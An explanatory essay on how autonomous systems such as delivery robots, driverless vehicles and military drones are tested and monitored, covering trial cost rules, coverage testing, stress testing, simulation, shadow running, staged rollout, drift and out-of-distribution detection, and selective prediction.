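Some Pentagon leaders want performance in the field to count for more than formal approval. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on an October 2026 letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, an effort to speed up the military's adoption of robots and drones. They wrote that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the military expands or cuts, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

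This argument has considerable merit. A test range cannot fully reproduce an enemy who changes tactics every month, and catapults that work in Germany may jam in Ukrainian mud. Colonel Cukor similarly argued that only battlefield use would improve Maven. West and Strasiser also want commanders in Europe and the Pacific to choose different mixes of systems, so they at least recognise that testing in one environment cannot stand in for testing in another.

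One argument for putting technical assurance first is that users cannot see some of a system's flaws. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in those conditions. A unit that tries the model in summer will find nothing wrong with it. Another argument is that when a weapon selects the wrong target, the people it harms had no part in the decision to accept the risk.

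The disagreement depends largely on whether users would notice a failure, and how much they would lose in finding it. When a drone fails to leave its catapult, the unit sees the failure within seconds and loses little. Field use is an efficient way to find that kind of fault, but it often won't reveal missed detections, or strikes on misidentified vehicles that nobody returns to inspect. A unit could use a system for months and learn very little about these failures, so formal tests with known right answers should carry more weight for them.

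Learning from use also requires someone to keep records. Three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. If nobody does, fielding a system early puts people at risk without producing the evidence that was supposed to justify the risk.

Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven at its start, has proposed placing qualified testers in the units that use AI. They could record how often a system was used and how often it failed, note the weather and the software version, and check a sample of its answers for accuracy. That would make ordinary use more like a trial. A tester under the unit's commander might be pressured to approve a system the commander wants, so it would help if testers also reported to someone outside the unit.

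Finding enough of these people may be difficult. The Pentagon division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ.

### When is one more trial worth its cost?

The considerations above can be put into a simple rule: run another trial if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. Take the delivery robot again, and suppose that its operator plans to launch a winter service. The robot may have a fault that makes it fail on 10% of snowy runs. Write:

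- q for the probability that it has the fault
- d for the probability that one trial would reveal the fault if it exists
- L for the loss over the winter if the operator launches with the fault
- R for the cost of fixing the fault before the launch
- c for the cost of the trial, including any delay

Another trial is worth running if:

q × d × (L − R) > c

This assumes that the operator will launch unless a trial reveals the fault, and that the fix works. If a trial finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to:

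new q = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose each trial consists of ten independent runs on snow and costs $2,000. If the robot has the fault, the chance of at least one failure in a trial is d = 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Let L be $100,000 and R be $20,000, and suppose the operator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot has the fault.

| Clean trials so far | Probability of the fault | Expected saving from one more trial |
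|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $15,600 |
| 1 | 13% | $6,800 |
| 2 | 5% | $2,600 |
| 3 | 1.8% | $900 |

The operator should stop after three trials, because a fourth would cost $2,000 and save an expected $900. Each clean result makes the next trial less valuable, so later trials of the same kind would not be worth their cost either.

Urgency raises c, the cost of each trial. If every trial also delays the launch by a week, and a week without the service costs $6,000, the full cost of a trial is $8,000. The operator should then run one trial and launch with a 13% chance of the fault. A larger potential loss justifies more trials, but the number of trials grows much more slowly than the loss. If the fault could cause $5 million of harm, 50 times as much, the operator should run seven trials instead of three at the original cost of $2,000 each.

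The rule also shows why the parties can agree on every test result and still disagree about when to stop testing. An operator who ignores harm to pedestrians uses a smaller L than a regulator would, and so stops sooner. A developer that loses sales during a delay has a larger c, which also leads it to stop sooner.

The value of q is a judgement, like the prior in a Bayesian calculation. The value of d is easier to overlook. Suppose only one of the ten runs in each trial is on snow, and the other nine are on dry ground, where the fault never appears. Then d is 10%, and the first trial has an expected saving of $2,400. The operator again spends $6,000 and stops after three clean trials and 30 runs. But the probability of the fault is still 24%, and the expected loss from launching is about $24,000 instead of $1,800. The robot has barely been tested on snow, but more trials of this kind are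 not worth their cost, so the operator needs a trial with a higher d.

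## Which tests find failures that a narrow trial misses?

A delivery robot that fails on snow can pass any number of trials on dry ground. A test team is more likely to find such a fault if it chooses the conditions deliberately, and the team can start testing before the robot leaves the building.

ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't make out a lane in fog. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. These categories help describe what each kind of test achieves. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly, and must show by statistical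 testing that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough.

For the delivery robot, a dry path is known to be safe. Deep snow is a known hazard if the operator has already seen the robot get stuck in it. Thin snow that hides a kerb may be a hazard nobody has thought of. Other scenarios are unknown but harmless. The number of scenarios in each group is a poor measure of the risk, because one common hazard can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

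### Listing conditions and measuring coverage

The team starts by listing the conditions of intended use. If it lists 6 terrains, 4 seasons, 5 kinds of weather and 3 light levels, there are 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 360 combinations. (Some, such as snow in summer, may never occur, but assume here that all of them can.)

Pairwise testing is a cheaper alternative to running all 360. It requires every pair of values, such as snow with dusk or gravel with rain, to appear in at least one test. Terrain and weather alone form 30 pairs and each test covers only one of them, so the team needs at least 30 tests. Thirty are also enough. Number the values of each condition from 0, run every terrain once in every kind of weather, and set the other two conditions as follows:

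season = remainder of (terrain + weather) / 4

light = remainder of (terrain + 2 × weather) / 3

All 119 possible pairs then appear.

The evidence for pairwise testing comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures require three or more factors. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, add that nobody has reported a failure that required more than six. Neural networks may not follow this pattern, so these findings are weaker support for pairwise testing of AI systems.

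Pairwise testing misses many failures that occur only when three conditions combine. In the 30-test schedule, each terrain meets each kind of weather at only one light level, so 60 of the 90 combinations of terrain, weather and light are never tested. A robot that fails only on gravel, in snow, at dusk would have a two in three chance of passing. Testing every combination of three conditions takes at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests.

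The 30 tests can also miss failures that happen only some of the time. Snow and dusk appear together in two of them. If the robot fails on 10% of runs in those conditions, it has an 81% chance of passing both.

The list may also leave out a condition, such as a nearly flat battery, or define one too broadly. A team with a single category for snow could test in powder but never in slush. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that safety guidelines leave the boundaries between categories to standards for each field or to expert judgement. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers usually combine such schedules with other methods, such as random tests.

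Coverage can also give warning of trouble before a move:

coverage gap = (pairs in the new place that are missing from the training data) / (pairs in the new place)

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, studied a model that had learned to detect planes in about 22,000 images from Southern California. They compared these images with others from Northern California by checking which pairs of properties appeared in each set. Each pair combined a colour or brightness property with whether the image showed a plane. Of the 67 pairs in the northern images, 8 (12%) were missing from the southern images, and all 8 involved planes. Only 1 of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the north. The model was 93% accurate in the north, short of the 98% the researchers wanted.

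They then looked for which combinations of five properties the southern data lacked, and added 157 northern images with those combinations to the training set. Accuracy rose to 97%, compared with 95% when they added the same number of random images. But they also removed the added images from the test set. If those images were mostly hard cases, removing them could account for up to about 1.5 points of the 2-point advantage.

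A pairwise schedule gives snow as many tests as sunshine, so its pass rate does not predict the failure rate in service. The European Union's aviation regulator therefore expects developers to show that their data cover the combinations of conditions and also match how often each condition occurs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

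D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is a condition's expected share in service and Q is its share in the data. In the robot's earlier trial, 6 of 300 runs were on snow, but snow would account for 40% of runs in winter, which gives a D of 0.90. Stefani and colleagues suggest that a D of 0.5 or more puts the claim that the data match service conditions at risk, and that a D below 0.05 is excellent. The regulator sets no cut-off. With 120 runs on snow instead of 6, D would be about 0.03.

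### Holding out whole sites and seasons

A team with labelled data from several sites can estimate how a model will perform at a new one by training on all the sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each site. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise deciding first what will be new when people use the model. The team should hold out whole hospitals if the model will go to new hospitals, or the latest winter if it must work next winter.

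How data is split between training and testing can change a score a great deal. *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (Lee and Benes, 2026) describes a model that identifies a tree's species from a laser scan. The model ranked first on the public leaderboard for a collection of 25 datasets. On a random split, it identified 95% of 5,566 trees correctly. On the same trees, accuracy fell to 60% when the training data contained no trees of the tested species from the same dataset. Accuracy for silver birch fell from 91% to 25%, and for Scots pine from 96% to 69%.

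This test may exaggerate the drop. A dataset's other species could stay in the training data, so the model may have learned to associate that dataset's scanner with the wrong trees. But Lee and Benes found the same trend when they left out whole datasets.

A held-out score should also be compared with a baseline. *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026) describes a model that maps hazards from leached metals. At sites left out of training, its accuracy was 73–75%. A program that always gave the most common answer would have done about as well, because that answer was correct for 74–76% of the test points. Comparing the held-out score only with the model's 77–92% accuracy within sites would miss this, because the drop from the weaker sites looks modest.

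With few sites, the average is very uncertain. Suppose a model scores 90%, 85%, 80% and 60% at four held-out sites. The mean is 79%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 100%.

Held-out testing estimates the risk at sites the team has not seen, provided they resemble the sites it has seen. It can't estimate the risk in winter if nobody has collected winter data.

### Searching for failures in simulation

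Random simulation can waste a great deal of computing time on uneventful runs. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a program to cause failures. Ritchie Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe its use on a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, also give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

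1. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as the pedestrian's next movement or an error in the car's sensors.
2. The simulator moves forward one step and the car reacts.
3. The program repeats this until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out.
4. The program receives a score and adjusts its choices to score higher on later runs.

The score is the sum of the disturbances' log probabilities, so unlikely disturbances lower it. A run without a collision also gets a large penalty, which grows with the final distance between car and pedestrian. The most likely way for the car to crash therefore gets the highest score. A crash caused by three disturbances with a 10% chance each (0.1% together) scores higher than one caused by two with a 1% chance each (0.01% together).

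The search needs realistic models of everyone in the scene. It can also settle on one kind of failure, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes as a common drawback of methods that look for individual failures. A list of crashes also doesn't show how often they would happen on the road.

Importance sampling can estimate that. Testers make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then give each crash less weight to compensate:

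failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of the events in run i in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test.

For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 10,000, and the system crashes in half of those cases. The true rate is 1 crash in 20,000 trips, so 1,000 ordinary simulated trips have only about a 5% chance of including a crash. If testers add a cut-in to half of the 1,000 trips, they will see about 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000.

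The same runs can help predict the failure rate in another city. If drivers there cut in on 1 trip in 1,000, the weights rise tenfold and the estimate becomes 1 crash in 2,000 trips. This assumes that the system handles a cut-in equally well in both places. The method also fails if an event that can cause a crash has no chance of occurring in the test.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) used this formula with simulated drivers that behaved normally most of the time but learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. To train them, the researchers discarded the uneventful moments, which made up more than 99% of the data. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times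 as many. Crashes occurred in 0.3% of the method's tests and 0.000016% of the ordinary ones, and the two rates agreed after the first was reweighted.

Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so even millions of such tests would not reveal a failure that happens only in snow.

Their method also left open how well such searches work on commercial software, which crashes less often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for driverless trucks. In the test scenario, a vehicle merges in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its own position. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 2,000 runs.

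| Method | Runs | Share ending in a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0% | No crashes |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The figures for the two search methods exclude the 1,000 training runs that each method used. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generator of sensor errors, keeps the 30% of its output that brings the vehicles closest together, retrains on that, and repeats. It found fewer crashes than stress testing, which tended to repeat one pattern, but its crashes were more varied and required sensor errors that were much more likely to occur.

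A simulated crash isn't always caused by a fault in the software. Warner and colleagues judged that in four of nine crashes from diffusion-based sampling, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. They blamed the planner for the other five.

*From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners already use similar techniques to search for rare events, but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

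In ISO 21448's terms, a search turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and importance sampling measures how much risk they pose. Neither makes the system safer until engineers fix the fault or restrict where it operates.

### The simulation gap

A system can behave differently in a simulator and in the real world. For instance, DARPA's dogfighting program beat a human pilot in simulation, but in a real aircraft it made manoeuvres that led test pilots to switch it off.

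The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists several causes of this simulation gap. The simulator may leave out a feature of the real environment, or get the timing of sensor signals slightly wrong. Machine-learning models are especially vulnerable because they can be sensitive to details that people would consider irrelevant. The guidebook also warns that testers who don't run the system's actual software on its intended processors may miss important failure modes.

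Testers measure the gap between simulation and physical tests by running the same scenarios in both. They need to compare the results scenario by scenario, because the failure rates can match even when different scenarios fail. Suppose a robot fails 5 of 50 scenarios in simulation and 5 of the same 50 on a test track, but only one scenario fails in both. The failure rate is 10% in each case, but the simulation missed four of the five track failures and produced four failures that did not occur on the track. If outcomes vary by chance, testers also need to repeat the runs.

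Showing that a simulator matches real runs on dry ground doesn't validate it for snow. According to the guidebook, the usual methods can't validate a simulation in regions where nobody has live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. If the operator can manage only a few real runs on snow, it should probably use some of them to check the simulator.

Testers can also replace part of the simulation with real equipment. Feng and colleagues drove a real car on two empty test tracks while it reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary testing would take more than 20 million. The tests used the car's real steering and brakes, but because the traffic was virtual, they provided little evidence about whether its cameras would detect other vehicles.

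Warner and colleagues were uncertain how real sensors would perform, so they simulated the largest errors that the truck's requirements allow. If the sensors meet those requirements, the real truck should do at least as well as the simulated one. That reasoning fails if snow makes the sensors worse than the requirements allow.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system receives real inputs while a person or an older system stays in control. The team records the system's decisions, but nobody acts on them. The inputs have no simulation gap, because the snow, traffic and dirty lenses are real.

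The team looks mainly for cases where the driver and the software disagree. If a person had been driving when Waymo's software met the flooded road in San Antonio, the person would probably have stopped while the software chose to continue, and the log would have recorded the difference. A company can also run a new version in the background on cars that the current version drives. Suppose the new version would wrongly pass one stopped school bus in 1,000. A fleet that meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week would record about three such decisions in the first week, while the current version kept the cars stopped.

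A disagreement doesn't show whether the system or the driver was right, so someone has to review it. If the two disagree on 1% of 100,000 decisions, someone has to review 1,000 cases. The team should also check a sample of the cases in which the system and the driver agreed, because both may have missed the same hazard.

Shadow running can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control. If the driver brakes when the software would not have, the rest of the recording shows the results of the driver's choice. The software's small steering errors may never develop into a visible problem, because the driver keeps the car in its lane. Shadow running also can't show whether users would rely on the system too much, because they never see its output.

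### Staged rollout

When the system eventually has to act, the operator can use a staged rollout, which starts with a small number of uses and expands only if the results are good enough. Aurora expanded the conditions instead of the number of vehicles, gradually adding night driving and rain.

Suppose the robot has a fault that causes a failure on 1 run in 500, and the operator plans stages of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. The first stage has an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and the first two together have an 89% chance. Stopping at the first failure limits the harm to one run, while completing all 11,100 runs before checking would lead to about 22 failures on average.

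This benefit depends on someone noticing the failure and on the early stages resembling the later ones. If all the stages take place in summer, for example, a fault that occurs only in winter won't appear.

Staged rollout can reveal problems caused by the system's own actions, by its users, or by many units working at once. But problems that occur only with many units, such as the stalls during the San Francisco power cut, may not appear until the final stages.

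ISO 21448 also requires developers to plan, before release, how they will monitor vehicles in service, because some hazardous scenarios will still be unknown. This monitoring can record events like emergency reactions and unexpected takeovers by the driver. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' vehicles can show how often the relevant scenarios occur.

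### Comparing cost and the failures found

The costs in this table are rough estimates and depend on the system. For example, a team that already has a good simulator can run a search very cheaply.

| Method | Main cost | Failures it finds best | Effect in ISO 21448's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coverage | Low to moderate: at least 30 field runs in the example | Combinations of two listed conditions | Reveals unknown hazards among listed conditions |
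| Held-out sites or seasons | Low, if labelled data from several sites exist | Reliance on shortcuts specific to a site | Estimates the risk at unseen sites |
| Adaptive stress testing | High to build the simulator, then cents per failure | Rare sequences of events | Turns unknown hazards into known ones |
| Importance sampling | As above, plus data on how often events occur | Rare failures whose frequency matters | Measures the risk from hazardous scenarios |
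| Matched simulated and live runs | Moderate: track time and staff | Failures that the simulator leaves out | Checks whether simulated hazards are real |
| Shadow running | High: drivers and reviewers | Wrong decisions on real inputs | Reveals unknown hazards without acting on the system's decisions |
| Staged rollout | Possible harm to users and the public | Failures that depend on the system's actions, its users or fleet size | Reveals remaining hazards by meeting them |

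Using the cheaper methods first makes sense, partly because their results improve the later ones. The team can use a coverage list to decide which conditions to simulate, then a search to help choose which scenarios deserve expensive time on a track. But the early methods can all miss a condition that nobody listed, collected data on or built into the simulator. If thin snow over a kerb is such a condition, the team will probably first encounter it during shadow running or rollout, and only if those continue into winter.

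## Can a system tell that it has left the conditions it was tested in?

A system can sometimes detect that its conditions have changed. Detectors do well on inputs that look nothing like the training data, but they often miss the subtler changes that come with a new hospital or season.

Out-of-distribution detection checks one input at a time, so the system can withhold a single doubtful answer. Drift detection looks for a change in the whole stream of inputs. Each can miss what the other finds. If trucks go from 10% of a drone's frames to 80%, the stream has clearly changed, but every frame may look ordinary.

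### Three ways to score a single input

The simplest score uses the model's output. A classifier gives each class a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns these into percentages:

confidence in class k = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The detector flags a frame if the highest confidence for any class is below a threshold, such as 80%. Suppose the raw scores for truck, car and building are 2, 1.5 and 1. Confidence in "truck" is then 51%, and the detector flags the frame. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give 98%, and the frame passes. But scores of 2, −2 and −3 also give 98%, so a frame with weak evidence for every class can pass.

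Another method uses the model's features, the numbers a network computes just before its class scores:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features for each class.
2. Measure how much the features vary around those averages, and how they vary together. This gives a covariance matrix, Σ.
3. For a new input with features f, calculate its Mahalanobis distance from each class average μ:

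distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

4. Flag the input if even the nearest class is too far away.

The matrix rescales each difference by how much that feature usually varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has one of 10, a difference of 5 is five standard deviations in the first but half of one in the second.

The third method gives the input to an ensemble of networks trained from different random starts. If six of ten networks answer "truck" and four answer "car", 40% disagree with the majority, and the detector flags the frame when that share exceeds its threshold. Running ten networks takes about ten times the computing power of running one, which a small drone may not have.

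### Missed warnings and false alarms

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% raise false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image models at this setting. Detectors that used the models' outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Suppose a drone records 10,000 frames, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 40% of the unfamiliar frames and 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 40 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold might leave the operator about 50 false alarms to check (0.5% of familiar frames) but catch only 10 of the 100 unfamiliar frames.

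If the drone moves to a place where half the frames are unfamiliar, the original threshold gives 2,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 89% of alarms are now correct. The share of frames that trigger an alarm also rises from 5% to 22%, so the alarm rate can reveal a move even when a single alarm is weak evidence of one.

### How well do detectors do on realistic shifts?

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, gave medical models both irrelevant inputs and relevant inputs from other sources. With a skin-lesion model, a Mahalanobis detector flagged every photograph of a face but only 10% of lesion images from another collection, on which the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. With a lung-sound model, it flagged 98% of YouTube clips but only 46% of recordings from a different stethoscope, on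 which accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2%. Relevant inputs are not always hard to detect, since the detector flagged 98% of unfamiliar recordings in one test of a Parkinson's disease model.

Li and colleagues explain why such misses are common. A network learns features that distinguish its training classes from each other, but those features may not distinguish these classes from anything else. They trained a network on planes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

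Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but detection improves slowly with size. On one hard test, even the best possible linear rule for a very large model's features had an AUC more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues also trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection in most tests of new classes but reduced accuracy on distorted images of known classes by more than 10%, which could make the method a poor choice for an operator who needs the model to work in snow.

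*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed from one kind of image to another, so an operator can't assume that the best detector at the old site will also be the best at the new one.

### Why no detector can cover every unfamiliar input

Whether an input x is likely to be unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x | familiar)

The training data give information about the denominator of this ratio but not the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single measurement, which can be called brightness here. If familiar frames have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar frames have a mean of 2 and the same spread, the best rule is to flag bright frames. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this rule catches 64% of the unfamiliar frames. But if the unfamiliar frames are dark, with a mean of −2, it catches almost none. Flagging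 both extremes at the same false-alarm rate catches about 52% in either case.

Even the best rule for bright frames misses 36%, because the same brightness can come from either group. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that detection cannot be learned in some settings and gave conditions under which it can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that it can be learned if, for instance, familiar inputs occupy a region without dents or holes and unfamiliar ones never fall inside it. Nobody can confirm that images from a new place meet this condition before collecting some there.

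*Out of Distribution Detection*, a post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends detection as a last line of defence, after rigorous testing and monitors for known failure modes. It also warns that an enemy might design inputs to fool both the model and its detector.

### Noticing that the stream has changed

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement, such as brightness, in a reference set of frames and a recent set. For each brightness level x, let F(x) be the share of frames at or below that level. The test uses the largest gap between the two sets:

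D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

With n independent frames in each set, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. For 1,000 frames per set, that threshold is about 6 percentage points. If 40% of reference frames but 55% of recent ones are darker than some level, the 15-point gap triggers an alarm.

With a million frames in each set, a gap of 0.2 points is enough to set off an alarm, so a large fleet could get alarms over trivial changes. Consecutive video frames are also far from independent, which makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests 22 unrelated measurements at the 5% level has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm.

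*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) stresses that these tests detect change rather than harm. For example, if a model works equally well at dusk and at noon, shorter days will change its inputs without lowering its accuracy.

Concept shift can do harm even when the inputs stay the same, as with the captured armoured cars. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that tests on inputs alone can't detect such a shift.

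A test on outcomes can show that a system has left the conditions it was tested in. Suppose a model normally makes errors on 10% of cases, and the operator checks the latest 200 cases with known answers. The expected number of errors is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. An alarm set at 33 errors, about three standard deviations above the mean, will rarely go off while the error rate is still 10%. If the rate doubles to 20%, the alarm will go off about 91% of the time.

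A test that compares a model's predictions with outcomes has to wait for those outcomes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model that makes 300 predictions a day. The model's precision fell from 78% to below 70%, and no test on its inputs gave a reliable warning. A test on outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if outcomes arrived immediately, and several days later if they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, the test raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

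The correct answers for some cases are never recorded. For example, if nobody labels the people that video software missed, a test based on outcomes would detect a fall in precision but not in recall.

### Looking for harmful change without labels

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, tried to detect only the changes that lower accuracy. Their method, D3M, draws many alternative sets of predictions from a model's last layer and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model on a batch of inputs. It raises an alarm if that rate exceeds the rates for 90% of familiar batches.

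The table shows how often D3M and other methods each raised an alarm after 50 unlabelled inputs, in tests on three shifts known to lower accuracy.

| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | New photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | Tissue slides from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier that separates old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
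| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The allowed false-alarm rate was 10%, so a detection rate of 4% is no better than chance. The separating classifier worked best on the heart patients but was useless on the photographs. Detectron was the most consistent, but it needs the original training data and further training during use. D3M needs neither, although its results for heart patients varied widely between runs.

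Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the monitoring method D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing shares of patients outside that range, accuracy clearly fell and all the methods detected the change.

Estimating how far accuracy has fallen is harder. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for estimating it without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial distortions, but not for the full range of real ones.

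### Checking the stated conditions directly

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for. A robotaxi might compare its rain sensor readings, light meter readings and map position with the permitted limits. Engineers can write these checks as explicit rules, which are easier to verify than a learned detector. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes European rules that require a driving system to recognise the limits of its ODD.

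Some conditions are hard to measure. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses heavy snowfall as an example in a safety case for driverless trucks. The developer must show that the truck classifies the snowfall correctly, recognises that it has left its operational design domain (ODD), and responds. A camera model used to classify the snowfall may fail in unfamiliar snow. An ODD monitor also can't check for a condition that nobody listed.

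In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors on a model that finds runways in images taken from landing aircraft. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, a second flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges, and a third looked for unusual values inside the model.

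The model made errors on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41%. The rejected images included many that the model had handled correctly, equal to 31% of the whole test set. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate was still 18%.

Used alone, the monitor inside the model did best. Of the images it rejected, 38% contained errors, compared with about 22% for each of the other two, which is little better than chance. This is a weaker criticism of the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the aircraft within conditions its developers have made claims about. The researchers also counted a detection as correct only if it closely matched the runway's outline.

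Dario and colleagues then distorted the images. In the heaviest fog, the monitor of image properties rejected 95% of images, though the model was still right on 71%. A moderate frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the model's error rate to 39%, but the monitor rejected 19% of images both with and without the blur. They concluded that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

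### What happens after an alarm

When a driverless vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, it should hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. The stop may still be dangerous, for example in a freeway lane or in front of a fire station.

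A vehicle can also continue with reduced abilities. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that the abilities a vehicle needs after a fault depend on the fault and on whether the vehicle must keep driving or only reach a stop. A car whose cameras have a shorter range in rain might slow down and keep driving, while one that can't find its lane may have to stop.

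The alarm has to come early enough for the response to work. A truck travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and braking gently at 2 metres per second squared needs 25² / (2 × 2), or about 156 metres, to stop. If the alarm comes only after snow has cut visibility to 100 metres, the truck can't brake this gently and stop within the visible distance.

Handing over to a person also takes time, because they have to work out what is happening. Bad weather can set off alarms across a fleet at once, and remote workers may then face the kind of backlog that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

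Another option is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers can verify more easily. A delivery robot might stop using its camera model and creep forward only while a laser scanner shows a clear path. In *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025) propose a method that estimates over time how reliable an AI's predictions of other road users are, so that the car can intervene when reliability falls. They tested it in three simulated scenarios.

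A lasting change may call for retraining, which a fallback can't replace.

### Does withholding doubtful answers help the user?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI and the other six with it. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

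The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their "detector" caught every wrong prediction, which no real detector is certain to do. To imitate false alarms, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the AI's prediction was withheld or would have been.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
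|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

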